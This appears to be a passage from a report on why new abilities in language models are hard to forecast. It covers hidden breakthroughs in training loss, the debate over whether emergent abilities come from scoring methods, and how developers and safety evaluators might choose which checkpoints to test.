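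### Why sudden changes are easy to miss

A developer who watches only the total loss may not notice a new skill. In the table of five skills, learning to add removes about 4% of the loss, and real models learn far more than five skills. Minniti and colleagues used 64 artificial tasks to measure how much averaging smooths out sudden drops in loss. The loss on each task fell abruptly, but the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as a typical drop for a single task.

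Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a way to find such changes without knowing the skills in advance. They split the loss by example and by direction of movement in weight space, then grouped examples whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction. They tried this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position, but not by whether they involved carrying a 1 to the next column. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% under the new method. More than a third of the groups showed a sudden gain after the ordinary loss had flattened out.

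A model trained on Wikipedia had similar hidden changes, for example in its use of "to" and "from" after a clause. But the models had only 9 million and 40 million parameters, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation to measure the curvature of the loss. It can also identify breakthroughs only after they have happened.

The opposite error is to see a jump where there was steady progress. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which small models lack and which appear suddenly above a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the way researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the dispute. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right independently, the scores are:

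| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Per-token accuracy may improve steadily while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The ability would seem sudden to an evaluator who tracked only exact matches, but tracking the probability of each correct token could have let them predict it.

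Scoring does not explain every jump, however. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks, a model typically either succeeds or fails depending on its random starting weights, even when the score is a continuous loss. The share of successful runs rises gradually with model size, so a researcher who trains only one model of each size may see a sharp threshold that is partly due to luck.

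*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes an analysis of 1,186 models on six common benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described. Single skills could still appear suddenly, because a benchmark usually tests many skills. If models acquire them at different sizes, the overall score will rise gradually, just as the total loss falls gradually.

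That makes the most useful capabilities the hardest to forecast. Liu and colleagues give the example of school mathematics problems, which require fluency with numbers, planning over several steps and understanding the text. Nobody has a full list of the patterns such an ability depends on, let alone their frequencies.

Developers fine-tune their models on selected tasks after pretraining, and Huang and colleagues note that this can give a small model abilities it failed to learn in pretraining. Their theory allows for this, since the small network had enough capacity for the rare task but competition from other tasks kept it from learning it. So predicting when abilities will appear in pretraining is not enough to predict what the released model will be able to do. Fine-tuning can also help with prediction, and Zucchet and colleagues cite earlier work in which the performance of fine-tuned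 models on some tasks predicted whether larger models would acquire the ability.

### Which checkpoints to test, and for what

Developers test models at intervals during training, and each round of tests takes time. With a reliable forecast of when a capability or feature will appear, they could save and test checkpoints more often around that point. The rule for induction heads can already be used this way. For a run with Pythia's settings, developers could save many checkpoints from roughly step 200 to step 3,000 to catch both the predicted start and the later growth.

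The rule could also help in choosing a batch size, although forming induction heads earlier does not always produce a better model. In the same experiments, larger batches always made induction heads form earlier or left their timing unchanged, but with a fixed amount of text the final loss was lowest at 64 sequences per step.

Evaluators could use a predicted order to decide what to look for next. Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to check whether a new model is ahead of or behind schedule. For safety evaluators, it makes sense to test a dangerous task as soon as a model can do its parts. A missing part is not a good reason to skip the test, because in 22 of the 76 cases the combined ability appeared before at least one of its parts.

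A model's internal features could reveal a coming ability earlier than its behaviour does. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually built up features for a task while their performance was still poor, then suddenly mastered it. Hoogland and colleagues found that the parts of the induction circuit aligned before the model's predictions changed. To use these signs, an evaluator has to know which features matter, but for most abilities researchers have identified them only after the ability appeared.

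If developers could predict the model size at which a skill appears, they would know when results from a small model apply to a larger one. If Huang and colleagues are right, a small model's failure on a rare skill is weak evidence of how a model many times its size would do after training on the same text. Developers could roughly estimate when a model will learn a skill they are worried about by planting a harmless artificial task in the training text at about the same frequency and recording the step at which the model learns it. This would work only if the task and the skill are about equally difficult.

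Evaluators would still need to allow for chance. The developer of a very large model usually has one full training run to examine, and the results of Zhao and colleagues mean that a second run might have turned out differently. A forecast should therefore state a probability, such as a 30% chance that the ability is present by a given checkpoint. If the ability is dangerous, a 30% chance could be enough to justify fine-tuning a copy of that checkpoint on the task and testing it.
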